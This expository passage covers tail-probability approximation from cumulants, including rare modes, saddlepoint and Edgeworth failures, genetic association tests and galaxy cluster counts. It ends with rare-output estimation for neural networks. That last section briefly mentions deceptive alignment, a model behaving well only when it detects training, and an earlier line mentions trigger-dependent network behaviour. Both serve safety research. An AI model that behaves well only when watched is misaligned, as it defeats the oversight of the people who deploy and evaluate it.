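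$$\frac{\log(1+C_{n-1})}{C_{n-1}^{1/4}}.$$

For the moments of a normal distribution, $C_n$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$, so the bound falls roughly like $\log n/n^{1/8}$. Halving the bound takes more than 256 times as many moments.

A bounded range gives a better rate if we also know that the density never exceeds some height. Gilboa and Peled show that the gap between the upper and lower limits on a probability then shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of known moments. This rate, too, is for the absolute error.

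For a standard normal variable, the gap at x is close to $2\pi\varphi(x)/\sqrt{4k-x^2}$ when k is large. At x = 6, reducing the gap to a tenth of the true tail probability requires k to be about 37,000, which means about 75,000 exact moments.

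## Rare modes that hardly change the low-order cumulants

A *rare mode* is a small cluster of outcomes far from the rest, with very little total probability. For example, a pump may run normally until a valve sticks, or a neural network may behave differently when a certain trigger appears in its input. In the worst-case distributions of the previous section, the low-order cumulants gave no sign of such a cluster, but those distributions consist of a few carefully placed atoms. A smooth, ordinary distribution can also have a rare mode that hardly changes its low-order cumulants.

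Take

$$X=Z+10B,$$

where Z is standard normal and B, independent of Z, equals 1 with probability ε = 10⁻⁶ and 0 otherwise. Once in a million times X lands near 10, and the rest of the time it is a standard normal variable. The probability that X exceeds 6 is 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. Nearly all of that comes from the mode, since Z alone exceeds 6 with probability 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### What the mode adds to each cumulant

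The CGF of B is

$$\log\bigl(1+\varepsilon(e^t-1)\bigr)=\varepsilon(e^t-1)-\tfrac12\varepsilon^2(e^t-1)^2+\cdots$$

For small ε the first term dominates, and since $e^t-1=t+t^2/2!+t^3/3!+\cdots$, every cumulant of B is close to ε. By the usual rules for rescaling and adding, the mode therefore adds about $\varepsilon\,10^r$ to the r-th cumulant of X:

| Order | Cumulant of Z | Added by the mode |
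|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 10,000 |

For a mode M standard deviations away, the addition is $\varepsilon M^r$, which reaches 1 at the order

$$r=\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\log M}.$$

The mode is easy to overlook in cumulants below that order and quickly dominates those above it. For a mode with probability ε = 10⁻⁶, the order is 3 if the mode lies 100 standard deviations from the mean, 6 if it lies 10 away, and about 10 if it lies 4 away. A mode at 10 standard deviations with probability 10⁻¹² becomes visible only at order 12.

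The rule assumes that the bulk is normal. A non-normal bulk can have high-order cumulants of its own, which can mask the mode's contribution up to a higher order. Suppose the bulk is an exponential variable and the mode is 20 standard deviations away with ε = 10⁻⁶. The rule gives order 5, but the mode adds only 3.2 to the bulk's fifth cumulant of 24. The mode's contribution first exceeds the bulk's at order 7, where the mode contributes 1,280 and the bulk 720.

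### Estimates at the threshold 6

| Method | Estimate of P(X > 6) | Estimate ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 |
| Edgeworth, four cumulants | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0015 |
| Truncated saddlepoint, four cumulants | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0016 |
| Cornish–Fisher, solved for the probability | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0017 |
| Truncated saddlepoint, six cumulants | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.24 |
| Truncated saddlepoint, eight cumulants | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
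| Lugannani–Rice, full CGF | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 66 |

The four-cumulant methods give similar estimates, all about 600 times too low. These estimates would be about right for the standardised sum of 300 double exponential variables, which exceeds 6 with probability about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. That sum has skewness 0 and excess kurtosis 0.01, almost the same as X, which has 0.001 and 0.01.

Including more cumulants raises the estimate, since the mode becomes visible at order 6. But the estimate then passes the true value and keeps rising towards 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the six-cumulant figure is the best in the table only because the rising estimate happens to be near the true value at that order.

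### Why the saddlepoint formula fails between the modes

The tilted distribution can explain the error in the last row, which can't be due to missing information because that row uses the exact CGF, $K(t)=t^2/2+\log(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon e^{10t})$. Tilting a mixture of normal distributions gives another such mixture, and *Bounds on the Number of Modes of a Gaussian Mixture Density* (2026) gives the formula. When all the variances are 1, a tilt of $t$ moves each component up by $t$ and multiplies the weight of a component with mean $\mu$ by a factor proportional to $e^{t\mu}$.

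The saddlepoint for the threshold 6 is t = 1.367. This tilt multiplies the relative weight of the rare mode by $e^{13.67}$, or about 860,000. The tilted distribution is then a mixture of two normal distributions, with 54% of the weight on one centered at 1.37 and 46% on one centered at 11.37. Its mean is 6, as required, but only 0.05% of its probability lies within 1.5 of the threshold, whereas a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have 23% there. Daniels's density formula uses that normal distribution's height at 6 in place of the tilted density, so its estimate is too high by a factor of 16,000.

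The tail formula's error changes sign twice as the threshold moves across the gap:

| Threshold | Exact probability | Lugannani–Rice, full CGF | Estimate ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.28 × 10⁻² | 1.60 × 10⁻² | 0.70 |
| 4 | 3.27 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 × 10⁻³ | 31 |
| 5 | 1.29 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.59 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 |
| 6 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 66 |
| 8 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.52 |
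| 12 | 2.28 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.45 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.08 |

The formula works again beyond the mode because the tilted distribution has a single peak there. In the first row, a mode with a probability of one in a million makes the formula's estimate inaccurate at two standard deviations, even though the plain normal approximation is almost exact there.

The Chernoff bound still holds, but at 6 it is 1.3 × 10⁻³, about 1,300 times the true probability. K completely determines the distribution of X, so evaluating the complex integral exactly, instead of approximating it near one point, would give the correct probability.

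Large-deviation theory has a more severe version of this problem. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) works through an example due to Ioffe, in which the average of n standard normal variables is shifted by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The probability of landing near 0 falls like $e^{-n/2}$. But the CGF, scaled for large n, approaches $k^2/2+|k|$, and the rate function computed from it is zero everywhere between −1 and 1, which wrongly implies that landing there is not exponentially unlikely. The error arises because the calculation always returns a convex function, so it replaces the true rate function between its two minima with a straight line. Many different distributions lead to the same scaled CGF, so the true rate function cannot be recovered from it alone. Conditioning on the shift does recover it, because the rate function for each shift has a single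 minimum.

*Instantons for rare events in heavy-tailed distributions* (2020) proposes changing variables to make the rate function convex, which allows tilting to work for heavy tails. But a one-to-one change of variables can't merge two minima into one, so it would not solve the problem here.

The failure also occurs in sums of many terms, where the central limit theorem might be expected to help. *Condensation Transition in Entropy-Constrained Probability Spaces* (2026) studies long random vectors whose entries must sum to 1 and have a given entropy. When the entropy is low, an entry occasionally comes from a separate cluster of large values. The number of these large entries is approximately Poisson, even for very long vectors, so the distribution of the total has one narrow peak for each possible number. The required total of 1 falls between the peaks for zero and one large entries, and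 the usual saddlepoint calculation fails.

### Ordinary bimodal variables

A second mode doesn't have to be rare to cause trouble. Suppose that a variable comes from a standard normal distribution 90% of the time and from a normal distribution around 6 the other 10%. Its skewness is 1.78 and its excess kurtosis 2.98, so the cumulants give ample warning that it isn't normal. The table shows what the methods make of its density:

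| Place | True density | Normal | Gram–Charlier | Edgeworth | Truncated saddlepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main peak (0) | 0.359 | 0.186 | 0.290 | 0.198 | 0.254 |
| Gap (3) | 0.004 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.093 | 0.074 |
| Second peak (6) | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.017 |

Edgeworth and the truncated saddlepoint put probability in the gap between the peaks and give no second peak at 6. Gram–Charlier does surprisingly well, but it is negative between about 3.1 and 3.7. If the second peak is at 10, the Gram–Charlier density halfway between the peaks is −0.021. The Edgeworth and Gram–Charlier series are also both negative just below −3.3. *Constrained probability distributions of correlation functions* (2011), which tests Edgeworth expansions on a problem from cosmology, describes such negative regions as a generic feature of the expansion for strongly non-Gaussian distributions.

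The errors reverse past the second peak. The probability of exceeding 9 is 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, which Gram–Charlier overestimates by a factor of 8 and Edgeworth by a factor of 25.

Filling in the gap can also lead to wrong conclusions about a model's parameters. Goodman (2020), in *Asymptotic accuracy of the saddlepoint approximation for maximum likelihood estimation*, considers two equally likely normal peaks around −1 and 1, with an unknown common standard deviation of at most 0.5. Suppose we observe the value 0 and estimate the standard deviation by maximum likelihood. The true density at 0 is 0.108 if the standard deviation is 0.5 and 8 × 10⁻⁷ if it is 0.184, which strongly favours 0.5. The corresponding saddlepoint densities are 0.357 and 0.392, so the approximation favours peaks as narrow as possible. The saddlepoint is at t = 0, where the formula coincides with the normal approximation, and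 the empty space between the peaks has little effect on the mean or variance. Goodman doubts that any general-purpose approximation based on moments would handle bimodality well.

### Splitting on the cause of the mode

If we know that B causes the mode, we can estimate the tail separately for each value of B and combine the results:

$$P(X>6)=(1-\varepsilon)\,P(Z>6)+\varepsilon\,P(Z>-4)=1.0\times10^{-6}.$$

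The method doesn't require the two branches to be exactly normal, as they are here. The threshold is four standard deviations *below* the rare branch's mean, so even a crude approximation to that branch has a small relative error.

Cumulants can be split in the same way. Brillinger, in *The Calculation of Cumulants via Conditioning*, proves what is now known as the *law of total cumulance*. For the third cumulant it reads

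$$\kappa_3(X)=E[\kappa_3(X|B)]+3\operatorname{cov}\bigl(E[X|B],\operatorname{var}(X|B)\bigr)+\kappa_3\bigl(E[X|B]\bigr).$$

The order-r cumulant of X is a sum over every way of dividing r copies of X into groups. Each group gives the conditional cumulant of X given B whose order is the group's size, and each term is the mixed cumulant of these functions of B. There are five groupings at order 3, three of which give the same covariance, and 15 at order 4. For our X, the conditional mean is 10B, the conditional variance is always 1 and the higher conditional cumulants are zero. Beyond the second order, the only nonzero term is therefore $\kappa_r(10B)$, which is the $\varepsilon\,10^r$ from before.

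The branches have to stay separate until each has its own tail probability. Merging them earlier into four overall cumulants gives back a skewness of 0.001 and an excess kurtosis of 0.01, and the tail estimate is again 600 times too low. The law is useful when a later step needs the correct overall cumulants. It is a standard tool in the theory of random neural networks, for instance in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022).

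Splitting requires three things in advance: the variable to split on, the probability of each branch and a way to get cumulants within each branch. Choosing the variable is often the hardest. Splitting on the sign of Z, for example, would leave the rare mode inside both branches. *On the number of segregating sites* (2017), which studies a count from genetics, suggests looking for a quantity that makes the conditional distribution much simpler than the unconditional one. Finding the branch probabilities is itself a rare-event problem. The estimate is proportional to ε, so a tenfold error in ε causes a tenfold error in the estimate.

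Conditioning on a well-chosen quantity can change the estimate even when there are no separate modes. The Alignment Research Center gives an example from logic. Each clause of a formula names three variables and holds if at least one of them is true, and we want the probability that random true-or-false values satisfy every clause. With 100 clauses over 100 variables, each clause holds with probability 7/8, and treating the clauses as independent gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. But every clause is more likely to hold when more variables are true. If we instead fix the number of true variables, treat the clauses as independent given that number, and then average over it, we get 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, about 130 times as much.

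Saddlepoint methods can also do well on mixtures of a known form. Davison and Mastropietro (2009), in *Saddlepoint approximation for mixture models*, obtain highly accurate quantiles when one component is a single point and the other is continuous. A related approach keeps a separate set of cumulants for each known class of inputs. According to Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Fischer and colleagues did this in 2022 to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. The number of sets can become unmanageable, though, since 20 independent on–off causes give about a million combinations.

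### Tracking one high-order cumulant

Someone who doesn't know the cause of a mode, but has a rough idea of its distance, can detect it by computing a single cumulant of high enough order. For X, the tenth cumulant is 10,000, an unmistakable sign of the mode. One cumulant isn't enough to locate the mode, because a nearer mode with more probability could produce the same value. But if the mode is narrow and dominates both the eighth and tenth cumulants, its distance M can be found from their ratio, since the tenth divided by the eighth is M², here 100.

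An even moment is safer than a cumulant for ruling a mode out, because it can't contain contributions that cancel. The tenth moment of X is about 16,100, and Markov's inequality then gives

$$P(|X|\ge10)\le\frac{E[X^{10}]}{10^{10}}=1.6\times10^{-6},$$

only about three times the true value. Had the tenth moment been 945, as for a normal variable, the limit would have been 9.5 × 10⁻⁸, which excludes the mode altogether.

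One has to decide what distance and probability to detect before choosing the order, which depends on both. The amount of computation is another obstacle when X depends on many variables. A group of 256 variables has more than 10¹⁷ joint cumulants of order 10, so one would have to compute a particular combination of them without computing the rest. Wu and colleagues do this on a small scale in their work on neural networks. When the highest order they track is odd, they add a single summary number from the next order up to make estimated averages more accurate, not to look for rare modes.

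### Sampled and computed cumulants

Estimating high-order cumulants from samples does not solve the problem. In 100,000 draws of X, there is a 90% chance that none comes from the mode. When none does, every sample cumulant estimates the corresponding cumulant of Z. The sixth is then near 0, with an apparent standard error of 0.085, so the true value of 1 appears to be about twelve standard errors away. If a single draw does come from the mode, the mode's share of the sample is ten times its true probability, and the estimate is near 10.

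(The standard error is misleading because it also comes from the sample. If one can simulate X with B fixed at 1, a few hundred such draws describe the rare branch well, but that again requires knowing about B.)

A calculation from the rules that generate X can account for the mode without having to sample it. Suppose that B equals 1 when a hidden standard normal variable W exceeds 4.753. Integrating the normal density beyond that point gives ε = 10⁻⁶, and the cumulants of every order follow. Alignment Research Center similarly says that analytic bounds for neural networks can in principle reflect events that sampling would never detect. It adds that a description chosen to fit typical behaviour may still omit what matters in the tail.

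Approximations inside the calculation can lose the mode too. It is common to replace a function such as "1 if W > 4.753, otherwise 0" with the first few terms of its Hermite expansion. With terms up to degree four, the mean of B is still exactly ε, but the polynomial has only 1.1% of B's variance, so the mode's already tiny effect on the variance of X becomes 90 times smaller. Wu and colleagues avoid this kind of error by also expanding the powers of the function. This gives every moment of B exactly, because every power of B equals B and the expansion always gets the mean right. But ε is correct only if the distribution of W is. If W comes from earlier steps and only its first four cumulants are known, then ε is itself a tail probability estimated from four cumulants.

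## Tests on genetic association studies and galaxy clusters

Geneticists and cosmologists rely on tail probabilities that the normal approximation gets badly wrong. Researchers in both fields have compared tail estimates with simulations.

### Why genetic studies need tiny p-values

A genome-wide association study tests millions of variants, which are differences in DNA between people, to see whether any is more common among people with a disease. The p-value of a test is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the variant has no effect. With a million independent tests, a cutoff of 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false discoveries. Geneticists therefore usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million.

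The normal approximation fails when the disease and the variant are both rare. Suppose that 40 of 20,000 people are cases (people with the disease) and that 20 of the 20,000 carry the variant. If the variant has no effect, each carrier is a case with probability 0.002, so the expected number of cases among the carriers is 0.04. Treating the carriers as independent, the probability of two or more is:

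| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Exact | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Normal | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| Edgeworth, four cumulants | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Truncated saddlepoint, four cumulants | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Saddlepoint, full CGF | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Saddlepoint, full CGF, with the lattice adjustments | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The normal approximation makes an event that happens by chance for one such variant in 1,350 look like overwhelming evidence. The skewness is 5 and the excess kurtosis is 25, so the Edgeworth corrections are far too small to fix this error.

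### Saddlepoint p-values for single variants

Dey, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *A Fast and Accurate Algorithm to Test for Binary Phenotypes*, replaced the normal approximation with a saddlepoint one. Their test uses the *score statistic*

$$S=\sum_i g_i\,(Y_i-\mu_i),$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 for a case and 0 otherwise. The number $\mu_i$ is the probability that person i is a case, estimated from characteristics such as age and sex but not from the variant. The weight $g_i$ is the number of copies of the variant that the person carries, adjusted for the same characteristics.

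Since each $Y_i$ is an independent coin toss with a known probability, the CGF has a closed form:

$$K(t)=\sum_i\Bigl[\log\bigl(1-\mu_i+\mu_ie^{g_it}\bigr)-t\,g_i\mu_i\Bigr].$$

Dey and colleagues solve the saddlepoint equation numerically and use Barndorff-Nielsen's version of the tail formula. The only approximation in K comes from estimating the $\mu_i$.

To save time, the program keeps the exact terms only for carriers and replaces the non-carriers' contribution to K with that of a normal variable with the same variance. Non-carriers have small weights and there are many of them, so their total is close to normal. The computing time then depends on the number of carriers instead of the number of people. The program uses the plain normal approximation within two standard deviations of the mean, where no result could be significant.

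To check the p-values, Dey and colleagues simulated a billion variants with no effect on the disease, in samples of 20,000 people. A correct test should give a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸ for about 50 of them. They also ran Firth's test, an established but slow alternative.

| Cases and controls | Normal | Saddlepoint | Firth's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 18,000 | 1.63 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
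| 40 and 19,960 | 1.33 × 10⁻³ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

With 40 cases, the normal approximation produced about 1.3 million false discoveries and the saddlepoint about 35. The intended rate would produce about 50, with a random error of about 7, so the saddlepoint's rate is probably a little low. Testing 1,500 diseases against ten million variants with 2,000 cases would take an estimated 117 years of processor time with Firth's test and 1.09 years with the saddlepoint.

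These rates average over variants of many frequencies. The formula omits the lattice adjustments, so the p-value for a particular very rare variant can still be wrong by a factor of several, as in the example above. A billion variants are also too few to check whether a p-value of 10⁻¹⁵ is accurate.

The method was less well calibrated for ordinary p-values than for tiny ones. Geneticists measure calibration with an *inflation factor*, which compares the test statistics at a given rank with those expected if no variant had an effect. Its ideal value is 1. With 40 cases, the factor was close to 1 among the smallest 1% and 0.1% of p-values but only 0.48 at the median. Dey and colleagues attribute the low value at the median partly to the normal approximation near the mean and partly to the discreteness of S.

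They then analysed four diseases in about 18,000 patients from Michigan. The saddlepoint test found seven significant regions of the genome, each of which earlier studies had linked to the same disease. One was the cystic fibrosis gene, which the test detected with only 28 cases. The normal approximation gave many more associations, most of them probably false.

### SAIGE and the UK Biobank

Dey and colleagues' test assumes that participants are unrelated. *Efficiently controlling for case-control imbalance and sample relatedness* (Zhou, Nielsen and colleagues, 2018) presents SAIGE, a program that removes this assumption. SAIGE first fits a model in which relatives have correlated risks, then applies the saddlepoint formula to each variant. This matters for the UK Biobank, a large British health database, where 132,179 of the 408,961 participants studied had at least one relative in the sample.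 Cases were also rare, with fewer than one per hundred controls in 85% of the disease categories.

For colorectal cancer, with one case per 84 controls, variants with a frequency below 1% had an inflation factor among the smallest 0.1% of p-values of 1.68 without the saddlepoint step and 0.99 with it. A factor of 1.68 means that one variant in a thousand had a p-value below about 2 × 10⁻⁵, instead of the expected 10⁻³. For thyroid cancer, with 358 cases and 407,399 controls, the factor was between 4 and 5 without the saddlepoint step and close to 1 with it.

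In real data nobody knows which variants have no effect, so Zhou and colleagues also simulated a billion variants in 1,000 families of ten people. They report that SAIGE's false-positive rates were neither too high nor too low, even with one case per 99 controls, while methods based on the normal approximation had rates that were far too high.

The saddlepoint step is now common. *Evaluation of GENESIS, SAIGE, REGENIE and fastGWA-GLMM for genome-wide association studies* lists four popular programs that include it. *A Fast and Accurate Method for Genome-Wide Time-to-Event Data Analysis* extends it to the age at which a disease appears. The method found 611 regions associated with 12 common diseases in 282,871 UK Biobank participants, including 38 that a simple comparison of cases and controls would have missed. A study of US veterans, *Accelerating Genome- and Phenome-Wide Association Studies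 using GPUs*, used SAIGE to test more than 350 billion variant-trait pairs. If no variant had any effect, even a perfectly calibrated test would give about 17,500 false discoveries at that scale.

All of these programs have the full CGF. Their results show that the saddlepoint formula works at probabilities near 5 × 10⁻⁸, but provide little evidence about estimates from four cumulants.

### Matching a few cumulants of a chi-square sum

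Tests that combine many variants allow a more direct comparison. Their statistic is often a weighted sum of squares of independent standard normal variables,

$$Q=\sum_i w_iZ_i^2,\qquad \kappa_r=2^{r-1}(r-1)!\sum_i w_i^r.$$

Each square has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Every cumulant of Q is available, but a common shortcut is to fit a simpler distribution to only the first two or three.

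The oldest version, the Satterthwaite approximation, replaces Q with a scaled chi-square variable that has the same mean and variance. *How good is the leading eigenvalue approximation to quadratic forms?* (2023) describes it as decent in the middle of the distribution but very poor in the tails.

Liu, Tang and Zhang proposed a refinement in 2009. *Quadratic Forms in Gaussian Random Variables Theoretical Results and Applications* (2026) describes how their method standardises Q and fits a *noncentral* chi-square variable, a sum of squares of normal variables whose means need not be zero. The fit matches the skewness exactly and the kurtosis as closely as possible.

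However, the kurtosis never affects the fit for the Q above. The ratio of excess kurtosis to squared skewness is at least 3/2 for Q, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and at most 3/2 for a noncentral chi-square variable. The closest match is therefore always an ordinary chi-square variable, shifted and rescaled to fit the mean, variance and skewness.

*An efficient and accurate approximation to the distribution of quadratic forms* (2020) reports that moment-based methods are too inaccurate to control false positives at small cutoffs. Chen and Lumley (2019) point out in *Numerical evaluation of methods approximating the distribution of a large quadratic form* that earlier comparisons mostly covered sums of fewer than ten terms and p-values above 0.01. Genetic applications are far outside that range. *Approximations to the distribution of a large quadratic form in normal variables* (2018) considers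 sums of 300 to 12,000 terms and p-values below 10⁻⁴.

An example with an exact answer shows how large the errors can be. Let Q have 100 squared terms with weight 1 and two with weight 5. Two squares with the same weight sum to an exponential variable, so the tail probability has a closed form. For q above about 200, it is almost exactly $(5/4)^{50}e^{-q/10}$.

| Threshold | Exact | Two cumulants (Satterthwaite) | Three cumulants (Liu, Tang and Zhang) | Four cumulants (truncated saddlepoint) | Full CGF (Lugannani–Rice) |
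|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 7.8 × 10⁻³ | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 7.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.7 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 200 | 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.46 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 240 | 2.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.71 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 280 | 4.84 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.99 × 10⁻⁸ |

Three or four cumulants are enough to estimate probabilities near 1%. Near the genome-wide cutoff, the three-cumulant estimate is 150 times too low and the four-cumulant estimate is 600 times too low, while the estimate from the full CGF is off by 3%. Someone using the three-cumulant fit would declare a discovery whenever Q exceeded about 248, which happens by chance with probability 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, or 24 times the intended rate.

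The two large weights cause the problem. They make the true tail fall like $e^{-q/10}$, but the cumulants combine them with the other hundred weights, so the fitted tails fall too fast. Apart from powers of $q$, they fall like $e^{-q/2.7}$ with two cumulants and $e^{-q/4.7}$ with three.

The leading eigenvalue approximation in the 2023 article addresses this by keeping the terms with the largest weights and applying the Satterthwaite approximation only to the rest. It would be exact in this example if it kept the two largest terms. Dey and colleagues' treatment of carriers and non-carriers follows the same principle. A few cumulants summarize many small contributions well, as long as the few large ones are kept separate.

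Another option is to match more cumulants with a more flexible family. *Quadratic Forms in Gaussian Random Variables Theoretical Results and Applications* describes a method of Lindsay, Pilla and Basak that fits a mixture of gamma distributions.

### Counting massive galaxy clusters

Galaxy clusters formed where the early universe was unusually dense. In the standard simplified model of Press and Schechter, matter collapses into an object of mass M or more if the average density of the surrounding region exceeds the cosmic average by a critical amount. The fraction of matter in such objects is twice the probability of exceeding that threshold. Heavier objects form from larger regions, whose average density varies less, so the threshold is more standard deviations from the mean. The predicted number of the heaviest clusters therefore depends on the far tail of the density distribution.

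Cosmologists count galaxy clusters partly to learn whether the initial density fluctuations were exactly normal. The simplest theories of the early universe predict that they were nearly normal. A small positive skewness would noticeably increase the number of very massive clusters. *Effects of Scale-Dependent Non-Gaussianity on Cosmological Structures* (LoVerde, Miller and colleagues, 2007) calculated the effect with an Edgeworth expansion and found that the skewness allowed by observations at the time could change the counts by up to 40%.

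To predict the number of clusters, they used the expansion only to calculate the ratio between the counts with and without skewness, then multiplied this ratio by a formula fitted to simulations with normally distributed fluctuations. *X-ray Cluster Constraints on Non-Gaussianity* (2013) uses the same kind of ratio with higher-order terms. The ratio is easier to approximate than the tail probability because errors common to both counts cancel.

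Even so, an error in the variance can matter more than the skewness. LoVerde and colleagues found that a 5% change in the overall size of the fluctuations affected the counts more than skewness did in all but the most extreme models. For a normal distribution, increasing the standard deviation by 5% more than doubles the probability of exceeding a threshold originally four standard deviations above the mean. The two effects change differently with distance, so observations can partly separate them.

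With negative skewness and only the first correction, the expansion also gave negative probabilities in the upper tail, where the clusters are. In one of LoVerde and colleagues' examples, with a skewness of about −0.18, the estimated tail probability was negative beyond 3.2 standard deviations. Adding the second correction removed the negative region in that example.

LoVerde and colleagues kept only the skewness term in their main calculation and accepted the result where including that term's square would change the result by less than 5%. The range that met this criterion was smaller for stronger skewness and for more distant clusters, which formed earlier and so had to exceed a higher threshold.

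The same approach can describe where clusters are as well as how many there are. In *Scale-dependent Bias from the Reconstruction of Non-Gaussian Distributions*, Chongchitnan and Silk (2010) used a two-variable Edgeworth series for the densities at two places. They found that a type of kurtosis still compatible with observations could strengthen the clustering of the most massive clusters by 20–30% at separations of about 100 megaparsecs (some 330 million light years).

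### Keeping the skewness in the exponent

Matarrese, Verde and Jimenez had published a different formula in 2000, which keeps the skewness in the exponent, as Cramér's does. If z is the original threshold in standard deviations, the formula amounts to using the normal tail probability at

$$z\sqrt{1-\lambda_3z/3}.$$

LoVerde and colleagues compared Matarrese and colleagues' formula with their own Edgeworth formula. Matarrese and colleagues' formula was closer to a higher-order calculation for two of three skewness values, and the Edgeworth formula was closer for the third. But the higher-order calculation was not exact either, because it set the kurtosis to zero. Three sets of simulations had just appeared, and their conclusions about this general approach differed. In one, Matarrese and colleagues' formula agreed well with the simulated counts.

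*Estimating f_NL and g_NL from Massive High-Redshift Galaxy Clusters* (2010) explains why the choice matters for the most extreme clusters. The Edgeworth formula had done well in simulations, but its derivation assumes that $\lambda_3z^3$ is much smaller than 1. The heaviest distant clusters violate this assumption and were outside the simulated range. The article therefore keeps the terms in the exponent, and expects that version to work until $\lambda_3z$ approaches 1. With a skewness of 0.01, $\lambda_3z^3$ reaches 1 at 4.6 standard deviations and $\lambda_3z$ only at 100. (By the rule for tracked cumulants in an earlier section, leaving out the kurtosis would typically matter from about 10.)

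In 2017, Sellentin and colleagues still considered the Edgeworth expansion the only viable analytical way to derive the full distribution of matter, although they found that its original form worked only if the non-normal signal was averaged away.

### Primordial black holes

Primordial black holes are hypothetical black holes that would have formed from very large density fluctuations soon after the Big Bang. LoVerde and colleagues considered using them to test for skewness on much smaller scales than clusters can probe. They concluded that the threshold for forming them is far outside the range where the Edgeworth expansion is valid, and that the higher cumulants may not be negligible there.

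If a model says how the fluctuation X depends on a normal variable g, one can calculate the tail without any cumulants. LoVerde and colleagues use this change of variables to check their expansion. A simple case is

$$X=g+0.03\,(g^2-1),$$

which has a skewness of 0.18 and an excess kurtosis of 0.043. X exceeds 8 when g exceeds 6.69, so the probability is Q(6.69). (X also exceeds 8 when g is below −40, but that probability is negligible.) At a threshold of 4, which is more typical of clusters, and at 8, the estimates are:

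| Method | X above 4 | X above 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.40 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Normal | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Edgeworth, skewness only | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Edgeworth, both corrections | 1.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Skewness in the exponent | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

At 4, the Edgeworth expansion with both corrections is 5% too low. At 8, it is too low by a factor of about 140, while the formula with skewness in the exponent is too high by a factor of about 350. The product $\lambda_3z$ is 1.4 at 8, which is beyond the point where such a formula should fail according to the 2010 article.

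The exact calculation is only as accurate as the assumed relation between X and g. Adding a term of $0.001g^3$ to X increases its standard deviation by 0.3%, but makes a value above 8 almost four times as likely.

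## Estimating rare outputs of neural networks

*Low probability estimation* is the problem of estimating how often a neural network produces a very rare output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) start from a network, an exactly specified input distribution and a yes-or-no test of the output. The task is to estimate the probability that a random input produces an output that passes the test, when no sample of practical size is likely to contain such an input.

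Such rare outputs matter partly because a widely used model may run far more often after release than it did in training. A prompt that hardly ever occurs in training can also become common once people discover that it makes the model misbehave. The hardest case that Wu and Hilton discuss is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well only when it detects that it is still in training. They suggest choosing a distribution of inputs that gives some probability, however small, to any input the model could receive after release, and then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic.

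A good estimate could also help prevent the behaviour, because a developer could train the network to make the estimate smaller. Ordinary training can't do this for an event that never occurs in the training data.

### Passing cumulants through a layer

Cumulant propagation is meant to compute the answer from the network's weights, without running the network on any inputs. According to Wu and colleagues, Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced it in 2022 for arithmetic circuits, which combine numbers by adding and multiplying. That year, Fischer and colleagues showed how to apply it to multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, but their implementation focused on means and covariances. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues extended it to cumulants of any order for wide networks with random weights.

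Each layer of a multilayer perceptron multiplies a list of n numbers by a matrix of weights W, then applies a nonlinear *activation function* to each entry of the result. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the main experiments, the inputs are independent standard normal variables. Their variances are 1 and all their other cumulants are 0, so the calculation starts from exact values.

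The matrix step is exact too. If X is the list of activations and Z = WX, then the joint cumulants, which extend covariance to three or more variables, follow the rule

$$\kappa(Z_i,Z_j,Z_k)=\sum_{a,b,c}W_{ia}W_{jb}W_{kc}\,\kappa(X_a,X_b,X_c).$$

The main difficulty is the amount of computation required. For a layer of 256 neurons, the third-order cumulant has nearly 17 million entries, although many are repeats. Wu and colleagues store the highest-order cumulants in a factorised form, which reduces the running time by a factor proportional to n.

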